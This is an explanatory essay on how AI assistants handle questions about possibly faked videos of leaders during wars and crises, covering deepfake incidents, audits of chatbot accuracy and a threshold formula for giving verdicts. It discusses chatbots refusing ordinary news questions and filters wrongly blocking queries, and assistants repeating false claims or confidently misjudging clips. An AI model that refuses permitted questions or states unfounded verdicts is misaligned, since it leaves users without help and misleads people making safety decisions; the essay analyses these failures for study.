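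A false confirmation might also lead people to demand retaliation. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a deepfake of a foreign leader has this effect. The nearest study, described in Scimex's *When leaders frame aggression in conflicts as defence*, examined 261 manifestos from real conflicts and found that leaders often presented their attacks as defence. The researchers showed manifestos to two groups of 252 and 312 people, and put them to ChatGPT 2,162 times. Both the people and ChatGPT readily believed the false claims, and support for the leaders rose. This suggests that claims about who is the aggressor matter, but the study used leaders' own words, not faked recordings of an enemy.

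Other experiments suggest that identifying a deepfake may not undo its emotional effect. In research described by PsyPost, deepfakes of the American politician Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma lowered viewers' opinions of them even though viewers suspected the videos were fake. The effect was largest among the politicians' supporters, while people who already disliked them barely changed their ratings. Most people in country B probably dislike country A's president already, so a fake might not make them much angrier at him, but it could still make them more afraid.

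There is better evidence that broadcasters repeat false claims. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) reports that mainstream outlets in India and Pakistan carried AI-generated stories of successful strikes and captured territory in May 2025. In Sudan, members of the public made a fake recording of Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Such recordings were meant as satire or a warning about AI, but Mohamed reports that national television helped spread this one after people had identified it as AI-generated. There is no sign that an assistant misled the broadcasters in either case.

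A false clip might lead officials to misread an adversary's intentions, or soldiers to obey a forged order. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also describes the opposite danger, in which soldiers who have learned to expect fakes ignore a real order. These possibilities are mostly conjecture. Soldiers would normally check an order with their commanders, but they may be unable to if they have lost contact with headquarters.

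### What happened after earlier clips

The 2022 Zelensky deepfake tried to make Ukraine's army surrender. Zelensky denied it within minutes, and DFRLab reports that Ukrainians mocked the fake's poor quality. Some Russian commenters speculated that he had posted it in desperation and then changed his mind. No account of the episode reports that any Ukrainian unit surrendered. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky "could reply fast", but warned that later fakes might be better.

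A fake Putin address in June 2023 was closer to the border clip. Stations in Russian regions near Ukraine carried it, and it declared full-scale mobilisation and told residents of border areas to evacuate. The Kremlin's spokesman called it a hack the same day. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, writes that the broadcast led people to believe Putin had interrupted state television. Nobody seems to have recorded how many of them packed or left, and there is no sign that either army changed its plans.

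Fabricated statements attributed to commanders kept appearing after the fighting between India and Pakistan stopped. By December 2025, the Indian site BOOM had published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media since the conflict, according to its *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*. One deepfake showed India's air chief criticising the government hours after an Indian fighter jet crashed at an air show. BOOM had debunked the Pakistani army spokesman's "admission" within a day, but there is no good record of how quickly fact-checkers responded to most of the other fakes.

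These fakes don't appear to have driven the military escalation. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* begins its timeline with a deadly attack on tourists in Kashmir on 22 April, which India blamed on Pakistan. India struck Pakistan on 6–7 May, Pakistan retaliated, and the United States brokered a ceasefire on 10 May. The article mentions disinformation but doesn't attribute any of these decisions to it. A fake admission of lost jets might damage morale or humiliate a government, but it's a less obvious reason to attack than a fake declaration of war.

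The cloned recording of General Burhan appeared on X on 15 March 2024, 11 months into Sudan's civil war. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated, but Mohamed doesn't say how long this took. Of 106 highly liked comments under the post, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. The study doesn't report any violence resulting from the recording, and such an effect would be hard to isolate during a war.

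The most worrying precedent involves a video that was apparently real. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been ill and out of public view when he gave a stiff televised address at New Year 2019. Some opponents called it a deepfake. About a week after the address, soldiers attempted a coup, which failed. Forensic analysis later found no sign of manipulation in the video. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) says the allegation helped spur the coup attempt.

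Byman and colleagues more cautiously suggest that Bongo's manner led critics to question his fitness to rule, and that uncertainty may have been enough for people to draw their own conclusions. Confirming that the video was real would not have reassured the soldiers if they thought he was too ill to govern, but it might have if they thought the government was hiding his death. An assistant that called the video fake would have supported the suspicion that he was dead.

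In another case, in 2017, hackers spread fake written quotations from Qatar's emir, and several Gulf states then began a confrontation with Qatar. Byman and colleagues present this as an example of false information serving as a pretext. An assistant that debunks false information probably won't change the mind of a government that wants a pretext, but it could make it harder for that government to persuade its own citizens.

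### The case for serious concern

Wan, who directs the weapons of mass destruction programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that AI-enabled disinformation in the 2025 crisis "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly a nuclear one. He worries that future fakes could hide what is happening on the battlefield and change what each government thinks it has to do.

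Wan's best evidence is the falsehoods on mainstream television and the effort India's armed forces put into countering them. India's chief of defence staff said that countering fake news took up 15% of their time, according to a newspaper headline that Wan cites. Losing that time is serious in a crisis between nuclear powers. But the military must have recognised many of the stories as false in order to counter them, so the figure is weak evidence that fakes nearly misled commanders.

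Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worries more about how little time leaders might have. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and an intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour. American and Russian forces can launch as soon as they detect incoming missiles, which may leave a leader only minutes to decide. Officials trying to verify an attack would look at satellite data and other classified sources, but they might also check leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news.

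A fact-check is unlikely to appear in that time, but an assistant could answer. Dumbacher doesn't discuss officials asking an assistant about a leader's video, but she notes that the US Defense Department launched a platform of AI tools for its employees in December 2025. She also cites research in which people with average familiarity with AI tended to defer to its outputs, even on national security questions.

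Even a fake clip that doesn't fully convince an official could make other ambiguous evidence look much more alarming. Dumbacher suggests that an American leader who had just watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack, then sees a radar reading that is ten times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The chance rises to about 9%. If a fake declaration of war had already raised the official's estimate to 10%, the same reading would raise it to about 53%.

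Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that AI could flood analysts with false leads and give them less time to think. An extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) goes further, claiming that synthetic content often has more impact than traditional intelligence on early assessments and crisis briefings. None of the leader clips above shows this happening.

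Lin describes three possible crises, involving Taiwan, North Korea and a NATO exercise in Europe. Drollette (2026) acknowledges in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* that they are hypothetical but thinks recent history makes them plausible. He points to Polina Sinovets's account of October 2022, when Russia falsely alleged that Ukraine was about to detonate a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material. She argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from part of Kherson.

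That episode is good evidence that false claims can be part of nuclear threats, but weaker evidence that a viral fake could deceive a government, because the Russian government made the allegation itself. An assistant could have helped the public assess the claim, but Western leaders were presumably relying on their own intelligence about Ukraine's nuclear material.

### Why the danger may be smaller

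The government of country B has better ways to check the border clip than asking a chatbot. It can look for troop movements by satellite, ask its diplomats and call country A. These channels can fail, and some rivals have fewer of them. Dumbacher notes that Washington has a crisis hotline to Moscow but not to Beijing. Still, a false clip would usually have to pass several independent checks before it led to a strike.

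The record of failed fakes is also somewhat reassuring. Neither the Zelensky deepfake nor the Putin one had any visible military effect, even though both reached real broadcasters and so had a much better chance of working than a post from an account with 4,000 followers. But the record probably omits the most dangerous fakes. A cloned voice in a phone call to a single commander may never become public, and an army that fell for one would have good reason to keep quiet. Fakes have also improved a great deal since 2022.

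Loyalty may limit how much any verdict matters. Mohamed found that 37% of the coded reasons for distrusting the Burhan post concerned the person who posted it, and only 10.3% concerned AI. Separately, supporters of Sudan's army claimed that Hemedti was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated or showed someone else. Deepfake detection contradicted the AI claim. But in a survey by Beam Reports, 47.4% of the 378 people who had seen one of the videos distrusted it or were unsure. Some of them might have rejected an assistant's answer too.

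This evidence is limited because people who write popular comments about a war are probably more partisan than people who only read them. In the experiments described earlier, AI fact-checks did change beliefs on average. Someone deciding whether to leave home also has a strong reason to want the truth, whichever side they support. But loyal supporters could spread an assistant's mistakes further, because they will share a wrong verdict that suits them and ignore a correct one that doesn't.

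### Calling a real clip fake

A false debunk can help a leader escape blame for something he really said. Several experiments have measured this effect, known as the liar's dividend. In the largest set, Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. People learned about a real politician's scandal from text or video, and some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation.

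When a scandal was reported in text, a politician who falsely called the story fake reduced opposition by 10 to 12 percentage points, to about 32–34%, according to Brookings. The claim also won more support than apologising or staying silent. It mostly failed when the scandal was on video. In one of the two video experiments, the politician benefited somewhat from blaming opponents for the story, but pointing out that fakes are common didn't help. Trust in the media generally did not fall. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain, so an assistant that correctly confirms a recording might do the same.

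People may have become more ready to doubt video since then. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment run in early 2024 with 182 people, mostly students, recruited through German-language social media and a survey platform. Each person watched a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

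Both politicians were rated as better leaders after falsely calling the video a deepfake than after apologising. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. People were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated when the politician said so. But some of the gap may exist because apologising, which admits the fault, lowered the ratings. The researchers attributed only 0.20 points of the average 1.22-point difference to doubts about the video.

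Neither study involved a war or had a chatbot support the politician's denial. If an assistant also called the video fake, the denial would seem to have independent support, and the effect could be larger. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it fairly easily by adding a chatbot's answer to the same experiment.

False denials can also protect people accused of war crimes. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order may claim someone cloned the audio. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (2026) argues that such a claim can delay a trial and force expensive disputes between experts even if the judges eventually reject it. An assistant's old reply casting doubt on the video would be poor evidence in court, but the commander could still cite it in public.

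A wrong answer can also harm victims. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks found it authentic. They argue that a false accusation can succeed by creating "an interval of doubt", even if someone later disproves it. In a crisis, people may make their most important decisions during that interval.

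### What an assistant adds

Unlike a person passing on a rumour, an assistant can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people at once. Suppose 10,000 people near the border ask about the clip. If each has a separate 10% chance of getting a false confirmation, about 1,000 people will be misled. If they all use one assistant that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that all 10,000 are. The average is the same, but the second case is much more likely to make a whole town flee.

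Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. If an assistant's answers were inconsistent, like Grok's about the fake airport, people wouldn't all make the same mistake, but people on each side could find an answer they liked and post a screenshot.

An assistant may also seem more neutral than the other people arguing about a clip, because it has no obvious personal or national ties to either side. This advantage depends on the product, since Americans' reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines. In a war, people might also distrust an assistant made by a company in a country allied with or hostile to one side.

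People can quote a public answer as evidence, as they did with Grok's replies about the Netanyahu videos. Officials sometimes see these replies too. Huckabee, the American ambassador, saw one about his walk with Netanyahu and knew it was wrong because he had been there. An official in another capital who saw the same reply would have had to check with someone else.

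## Should the assistant give a verdict, decline, or help the user check?

In the worked example, the border clip is 76% likely to be fake after 20 minutes of official silence. An assistant could answer "fake" on that basis, decline to discuss unverified crisis footage, or use triage. Triage means separating what the assistant has established from what it hasn't, and telling the user what to check, what to do meanwhile and when to look again. Under triage, the assistant gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a set level.

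### Always give the best guess

The person at the border has to decide whether to stay or leave, whatever the assistant says. If the assistant withholds its estimate, they have less information to decide with. They will probably guess whether the video is real anyway, perhaps from the comments under the post, and the assistant may have searched more widely than the commenters. In experiments, AI fact-checks have also made people's beliefs more accurate on average.

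However, those averages come mostly from claims for which evidence could be found. An assistant that always guesses will call a clip fake whether it is 51% or 99% confident, and a frightened reader may remember only the word "fake". If thousands of people ask the same assistant, they may all get the same wrong answer.

### Decline to discuss the clip

An assistant that never discusses unverified crisis footage can't mislead anyone about it, and neither side can quote the assistant as support. This policy works even if the assistant is bad at judging its own confidence. Full Fact concluded from its trial that people can't rely on chatbots as a foolproof way to check claims, "especially in breaking news situations".

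But a blanket rule against verdicts would prevent even easy ones. If an assistant finds the border clip in a broadcast from three years ago, it can show that the president didn't record it tonight, and it would be strange not to say so. Refusals could also add to the liar's dividend, because an authentic recording of a general ordering a massacre would get the same refusal as a deepfake.

The rule is also hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as crisis footage and how much confirmation makes it "verified". An automatic filter may get this wrong, as Perplexity's did when it flagged a question about Maduro's capture as likely fraud.

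NewsGuard, quoted in The Decoder, has criticised the policy more generally, saying that refusing to answer "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

### The threshold for a verdict

Triage needs a rule for when the evidence is good enough. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and no verdict earns 0. If the assistant's confidence in its verdict is p, the verdict's average score is:

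p − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero when p is greater than (1 − p) × k. Adding p × k to both sides gives p × (1 + k) > k, so a verdict pays only when:

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

A verdict does more good than harm on average when the odds of being right are better than k to 1, where k is the harm of a wrong verdict divided by the good of a right one. If a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the odds must be better than 9 to 1, which means more than 90% confidence.

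| Cost of a wrong verdict (k) | Confidence needed | Border clip after 20 minutes (76% fake) | Border clip after three hours (95% fake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Verdict | Verdict |
| 3 | 75% | Verdict, barely | Verdict |
| 9 | 90% | No verdict | Verdict |
| 19 | 95% | No verdict | Break-even |
| 99 | 99% | No verdict | No verdict |

With k = 9, calling the clip fake would score −1.40 on average after 20 minutes and +0.50 after three hours. A flag from the detector would justify a verdict after 20 minutes if it raised the estimated probability that the clip is fake to 93%, but not if compression kept the estimate at 84%. An assistant that doesn't know how compression affects the detector should therefore withhold a verdict.

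The formula also assumes that the assistant is calibrated. If its verdicts at 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, they will score −1.00 on average with k = 9, and it would do better to say nothing. The starting odds are uncertain too. If the chance of a fake starts at 20%, three hours of silence raises it only to 83%. The 95% figure therefore permits a verdict only if the assistant has good reason to start near even odds.

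Sometimes the assistant can answer a slightly different question with more confidence. In the version of the example that allowed for old footage, an assistant with a 90% threshold could say that the president probably hadn't made the announcement tonight (91%), but not that the clip was a deepfake (82%).

Until somebody tests whether people behave differently when they read "probably fake" instead of "fake", it seems safer to hold both verdicts to the same threshold. The experiments on hedging gave mixed results, and none involved a decision about safety. There is a serious argument for a lower threshold, because a hedged verdict may do less harm when it turns out to be wrong. If a hedged mistake lost only 2 points and a hedged right answer still earned 1, the threshold would be 67%, and the assistant could call the border clip "probably fake" after 20 minutes. Even without a lower threshold,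 the assistant can still say that a real address would normally be on official channels by now, which tells the user which way the evidence leans and why.

### Should both mistakes cost the same?

A single k penalizes false confirmations and false debunks equally, but one is often more harmful than the other. After a false confirmation, the border resident might lose a night's sleep and make a pointless drive. After a false debunk, they might stay in a house that is about to be shelled. If the penalty is 19 for a false debunk and 4 for a false confirmation, the assistant needs 95% confidence to call the clip fake but only 80% to call it real.

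For a television producer deciding whether to broadcast the clip, wrongly calling it real could be the worse mistake. Airing a fake declaration of war could frighten a whole country, while waiting an hour to air a real one does less damage. A public reply reaches both producers and people for whom wrongly calling the clip fake is worse, so it should probably meet the stricter threshold for each verdict. In a private chat, the assistant can ask what decision the person is facing.

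Unequal thresholds could also hide bias. A developer could demand 99% confidence before confirming embarrassing clips of a friendly government and 70% for those of a hostile one. The threshold should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do in the reader's situation, never on which leader is in the clip. That harm also shouldn't change the probability the assistant gives. If it thinks the clip is 76% likely to be fake, it shouldn't exaggerate the chance that it's real to get someone to leave.

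### People who can't wait

A score of zero for withholding a verdict is right only if waiting does the user no harm. If waiting loses the user c points, giving a verdict has the higher expected score when p is greater than (k − c) ÷ (1 + k). With k = 9 and c = 1.5, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%, and the assistant would give a verdict on the border clip after 20 minutes.

A verdict on the clip is a poor guide to what a resident in danger should do, so the danger is a weaker reason to guess than it seems. Suppose that staying through a strike is 100 times as bad as leaving home. If leaving avoids the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a strike exceeds 1%. After 20 minutes there is still a 24% chance that the announcement is real, and after three hours a 5% chance. Not every real announcement would lead to a strike on this town, but the risk could easily stay above 1%. The resident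 could reasonably believe that the clip is fake and leave anyway.

Leaving can be dangerous too, especially if the roads are under fire, and that would change the numbers. But easier precautions, such as checking the local alert system or finding the nearest shelter, make sense even if the clip is unlikely to be real. An assistant can recommend them without deciding whether it is.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, includes a similar situation in which a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen. The approved answer suggests leaving immediately and then contacting the emergency services or the gas provider. It doesn't first try to establish whether there is a leak.

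### Who decides how costly a mistake is?

In practice, the developer sets k through the model's training and instructions, usually without giving it a number. A pilot test in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much instructions can matter. GPT-4o judged news headlines with pictures, using Google search results. When instructed only to look for signs of forgery, it declined 21% of the time and was right 71% of the time. When also instructed to persuade the user, it never declined and was right every time. The pilot used only a handful of items, so the perfect score means little, but the change in refusals came from the wording alone.

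Outside auditors also influence k. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) counts both a repeated falsehood and a refusal as failures. Under that measure a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, so k is effectively zero and a chatbot scores best by always guessing. NewsGuard also publishes the rate of false claims separately, so readers who look beyond the headline figure can distinguish wrong answers from refusals.

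Users know their own circumstances best, but they usually don't know how reliable the assistant is. If someone in a private chat asks for the assistant's best estimate anyway, refusing seems paternalistic. The assistant could give its 76% estimate and explain how rough it is. When someone tags a bot under a viral post, other people will also read the reply, so that person's wish for a quick guess should count for less.

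Governments have a legitimate interest in public safety, but they are a poor choice to set the threshold for verdicts on clips of their own leaders. Developers could instead publish the threshold they aim for and let private users ask for estimates below it.

### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard's audits offer a rough comparison of declining and answering. The company asks each chatbot about false claims spreading online in three ways. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates someone trying to produce propaganda. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the company tests claims in the month they spread, so the chatbots may have fewer fact-checks to find than they would later.

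In August 2024, the ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* explains that developers had trained most of them to decline most questions about news and politics. A year later, they answered every question, and they both repeated and debunked more falsehoods.

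| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | Declined | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Which year's chatbots did better depends on k. In the scoring system above, the 2024 chatbots earn 0.51 − 0.18k and the 2025 ones earn 0.65 − 0.35k. The scores are equal when k is about 0.8, so the more cautious 2024 chatbots score higher if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. With k = 9, the 2024 chatbots score −1.11 and the 2025 ones score −2.50, so a chatbot that declined every question would have beaten both with a score of zero. That result is partly unfair, because a third of the prompts were written as if by someone who wanted propaganda, and misleading such a person isn't really the harm in question.

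Refusals fell by 31 points, while falsehoods rose by 17 and debunks by 14. We can't tell from these totals whether the chatbots got most of the formerly declined questions wrong, because some of the new falsehoods replaced debunks. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. Claude had also stopped declining, but it repeated 10% in both years. Each chatbot's rate seems to come from only about 30 answers, so these results could be partly chance.

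Chatbots also gained web search between the two audits, and the claims changed every month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) for July found few refusals and relatively few falsehoods, a month before the worst result. The June audit, which included claims about the war between Israel and Iran, found more of both. In the June audit, NewsGuard (2025) warned that false claims can reach chatbots before accurate reporting exists, which is also the danger with the border clip.

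Declining to answer, even often, is useful only if the assistant does so mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong. Reuters' *DeepSeek's chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit* reports that the chatbot gave vague or unhelpful answers 53% of the time and still repeated false claims 30% of the time. When it did give a clear answer, it was wrong nearly two times in three.

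Results from 2026 are somewhat better than those from August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated more than 28% of false claims in January. Its public summary doesn't include a refusal rate, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots had become more cautious again.

Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims. ChatGPT Voice repeated the claims in 22% of its answers and Gemini Live in 23%. Amazon's Alexa+ never repeated them and often explained why they were false. Amazon credited this to its partnerships with news organisations, including the Associated Press and Reuters. So an assistant can refuse to spread a claim and still be informative, at least when its sources have covered the story.

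Like NPR's test, NewsGuard's audits use only false claims, so they can't detect false debunks.

### Where people go after a refusal

A common objection to declining is that people will ask a worse source instead. NPR's test in July 2026 supports this, since ordinary search results left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did. The AI summaries above those results did worse overall than the links, although Google's usually debunked the false story while Bing's usually failed to. Someone who leaves a cautious chatbot for a search engine may still get an AI's answer, but from a weaker system.

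An experiment on different kinds of help also suggests that sending people away has a drawback. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) asked 961 Americans to judge claims about politics, health and international affairs. One group read an AI verdict with its sources. Another used an AI system to explore the evidence in steps, choosing what to examine and making a provisional judgment along the way. A third group searched on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news.

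| Kind of help | Accuracy straight afterwards | Accuracy on new claims ten days later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided checking with AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Searching alone | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

People who searched alone were about 11 points less accurate at first than those who had help from the AI. A user whose question the assistant declines is at best in the same position as the people who searched alone, and may well be worse off. The researchers interviewed eight people about checking claims unaided, and many had given up within five minutes. Churina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which searching online sometimes increased people's belief in false claims.

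This experiment is good evidence against simply refusing to answer when a reliable answer exists. It is weaker evidence against refusing soon after a video appears, because professional fact-checkers had already covered nearly every claim it tested. Twenty minutes after the border clip appears, a search finds little, and the assistant may have found little too. A confident wrong verdict could then leave the user worse off than the search would.

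### Is triage a polite refusal?

General advice can amount to a refusal to help. "Follow official sources and be careful what you share" applies to every clip, so it gives the border resident no information about this one. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user on a video call asks if they are chopping vegetables correctly. The Model Spec treats a similar answer, which only recommends professional guidance, as a violation and labels it "Refuses to be helpful". The approved answer admits that the assistant isn't an expert and points out that the user's grip looks loose.

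An assistant that uses triage properly does some of the checking itself. It can report that the presidency's website and the state broadcaster carry no such speech, which the user may not have known, and it will give a verdict if the evidence becomes strong enough. If the assistant would have given the same reply about another clip, it has probably refused to answer.

In the Althea experiment, people guided through checking the evidence had almost the same immediate accuracy as people given a verdict, so an assistant can help users check without leaving them less well informed. But the guided group also saw the system's synthesis of the evidence, which the paper at one point describes as a verdict delivered later. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people do equally well when the assistant never gives a conclusion.

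Triage also depends on the assistant recognising when the evidence is insufficient, which AI systems have done poorly. Churina and colleagues tested their system on a standard collection of claims using the F1 score, which combines how many cases of a given type a system finds with how often it is right when it reports one, and has a maximum of 1. Their system scored 0.68 on true claims and 0.80 on false ones, but only 0.23 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The three other systems they compared scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on these claims. They were older systems, and newer models may do better, but an assistant with this weakness would give verdicts in many cases where it should hold back.

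A longer, more helpful reply also gives an assistant more chances to make mistakes. When Full Fact asked if Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. An assistant that avoids a verdict on the border clip could still mislead the user with a false detail about troop movements.

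### Whether people learn to check for themselves

The evidence that triage teaches users to check claims, as some of its defenders say it does, is poor. Ten days after the Althea experiment, people in both AI groups judged new claims no better than those who had read unrelated news. They had also forgotten much of what they had learned about the original claims, on which accuracy fell from 85.2% to 57.5% in the verdict group and from 84.1% to 58.3% in the guided group.

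People who had searched alone did much better on the new claims, scoring 77.1%. This suggests that practice without help builds skill, but the researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Only 45.8% of the group returned for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% of the others, and those who returned may have been the more capable or motivated ones. They also did the same kind of task both times, while the AI groups no longer had their tool.

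Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real. Talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points during the conversation. After each conversation they judged new items alone, and by week four their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because they did worse on fake items.

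This result doesn't establish that the chatbot damaged people's judgment, because the study had no comparison group that never used it. People may have grown tired or bored during the later sessions. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and that drop could have been chance. The chatbot was also meant to persuade people of the right answer, so the study doesn't show what a chatbot designed for teaching would do.

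In the study, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to detect fakes better at the start of their sessions, and those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to do worse. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may well behave differently with people who are already good at the task.

Neither study gives a reason to withhold a well-supported verdict in order to teach the user to check videos. The person at the border needs an accurate answer tonight. Schools and libraries can teach those skills at a calmer time, and the Althea results suggest that their lessons should include practice without AI.

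### What developers' rules ask for

Developers' published rules mostly favour admitting uncertainty, but they don't say how confident an assistant should be before giving a verdict. The October 2025 Model Spec lists "expressing uncertainty" as one way to reduce harm from a model's errors, along with giving users the information to make their own decisions. The first version, from May 2024, ranked a hedged right answer above no answer, no answer above a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer last. That order fits the formula above, but it has no numbers, so it can't be used to decide whether 76% is enough.

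*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, a default that users and developers can override fairly easily. A user who demands a plain yes or no might therefore get a verdict with no mention of uncertainty. The rule against lying had a higher status in that version. The rule on preventing imminent harm has the highest status, so nobody can override it, and it would support giving the border resident basic safety advice.

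OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification applies to questions such as "Why is our president attacking them?", which has an unsupported premise. The new section is relevant because ChatGPT's answers in NewsGuard's video test seldom mentioned that it couldn't detect AI footage.

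Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o followed the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover all the rules, so compliance on breaking news could be higher or lower.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated, conveying no more or less confidence than it has. It should also respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and should not be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. Together these principles come close to triage and would count against both a bold guess and an empty refusal. The constitution gives no number for a case like the border clip. Asked about its chatbot's performance in the NPR test, Anthropic said that Claude is designed "to note when claims are disputed".

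xAI's published instructions for Grok have put more emphasis on scepticism. In 2025 they told Grok to look for a range of sources on current events and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. That may help with slanted commentary, but it offers little guidance when the only sources are strangers arguing about a 20-minute-old video. Those instructions set no level of confidence below which Grok should withhold a verdict, and xAI has revised them repeatedly.

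In 2025, Google's guidelines for the Gemini app told it to avoid inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, such as incorrect news about ongoing violence. This is the closest of the four to the border case. But the rule doesn't specify how to avoid such inaccuracies, so an assistant could try to follow it by declining, by triage or by guessing very carefully.

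## What should the reply say?

The person at the border will see only a few sentences, whatever rules the developer adopts. Newsrooms and public health agencies have had to write short messages like this for years, often before they knew the facts, and an assistant can learn a lot from them.

A useful starting point is Northwest Center for Public Health Practice's *Emergency Risk Communication*, a template for the first message in a public health emergency. It opens with empathy, then sets out what the agency knows, what it doesn't know and how it plans to find out. It closes with a commitment to help and directions to more information. An assistant can follow most of this, although it can't credibly promise to see anybody through a war. For a leader clip, the reply needs six parts:

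1. The clip's present status, with the time of the check
2. What the assistant searched, and what it found and didn't find
3. Which question is still open
4. What to do meanwhile
5. Where a confirmation or denial would appear first
6. When to ask again

### What each part is for

The status comes first because a frightened reader may not read any further. According to Northwest Center for Public Health Practice's *Acknowledge Uncertainty*, saying "I don't know" can build credibility, especially with a reason. The reply should also give the time of the search, because the status could be out of date within minutes and an assistant can easily repeat an old result in a new message. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) draws on a study in which 22 public service media organisations evaluated more than 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot,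 Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. In June 2025, for example, Copilot wrote that two astronauts would return to Earth that February, although they were already home.

The list of searches lets the user judge how thorough the assistant was. After concerns about its use of amateur footage from the Arab Spring, the BBC began warning viewers when it couldn't independently verify a video, as Ashwell reports in *User-generated content now comes with cautions at the BBC*. One warning, quoted in iMediaEthics' *BBC to Flag User-Generated Content it can't 'Fully Authenticate'*, said the BBC hadn't fully authenticated the footage but believed it was genuine after "additional checks". The warning didn't describe those checks, so viewers couldn't judge how thorough they were.

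The news agency AP was more specific. Its note to clients, reproduced in Poynter (2012), warned that such footage "cannot be absolutely verified" and then listed the checks. For instance, regional experts had translated the sound and compared the content with known places and events. This level of detail is useful because, as Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* points out, anyone on the internet can claim to have verified a picture.

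An assistant should list only the searches it ran, and it shouldn't treat a lack of reports as a denial. Perplexity made the second mistake when a tester asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It found nothing about the salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one.

The reply needs the third part because "is this real?" is too broad a question to check. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, interviewed for ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, advises against asking it because it pushes a model to guess beyond the image. He suggests narrower requests, such as asking the model to describe what is visible or list what would need confirming elsewhere. Few frightened people will do that, so the assistant should break the question up for them.

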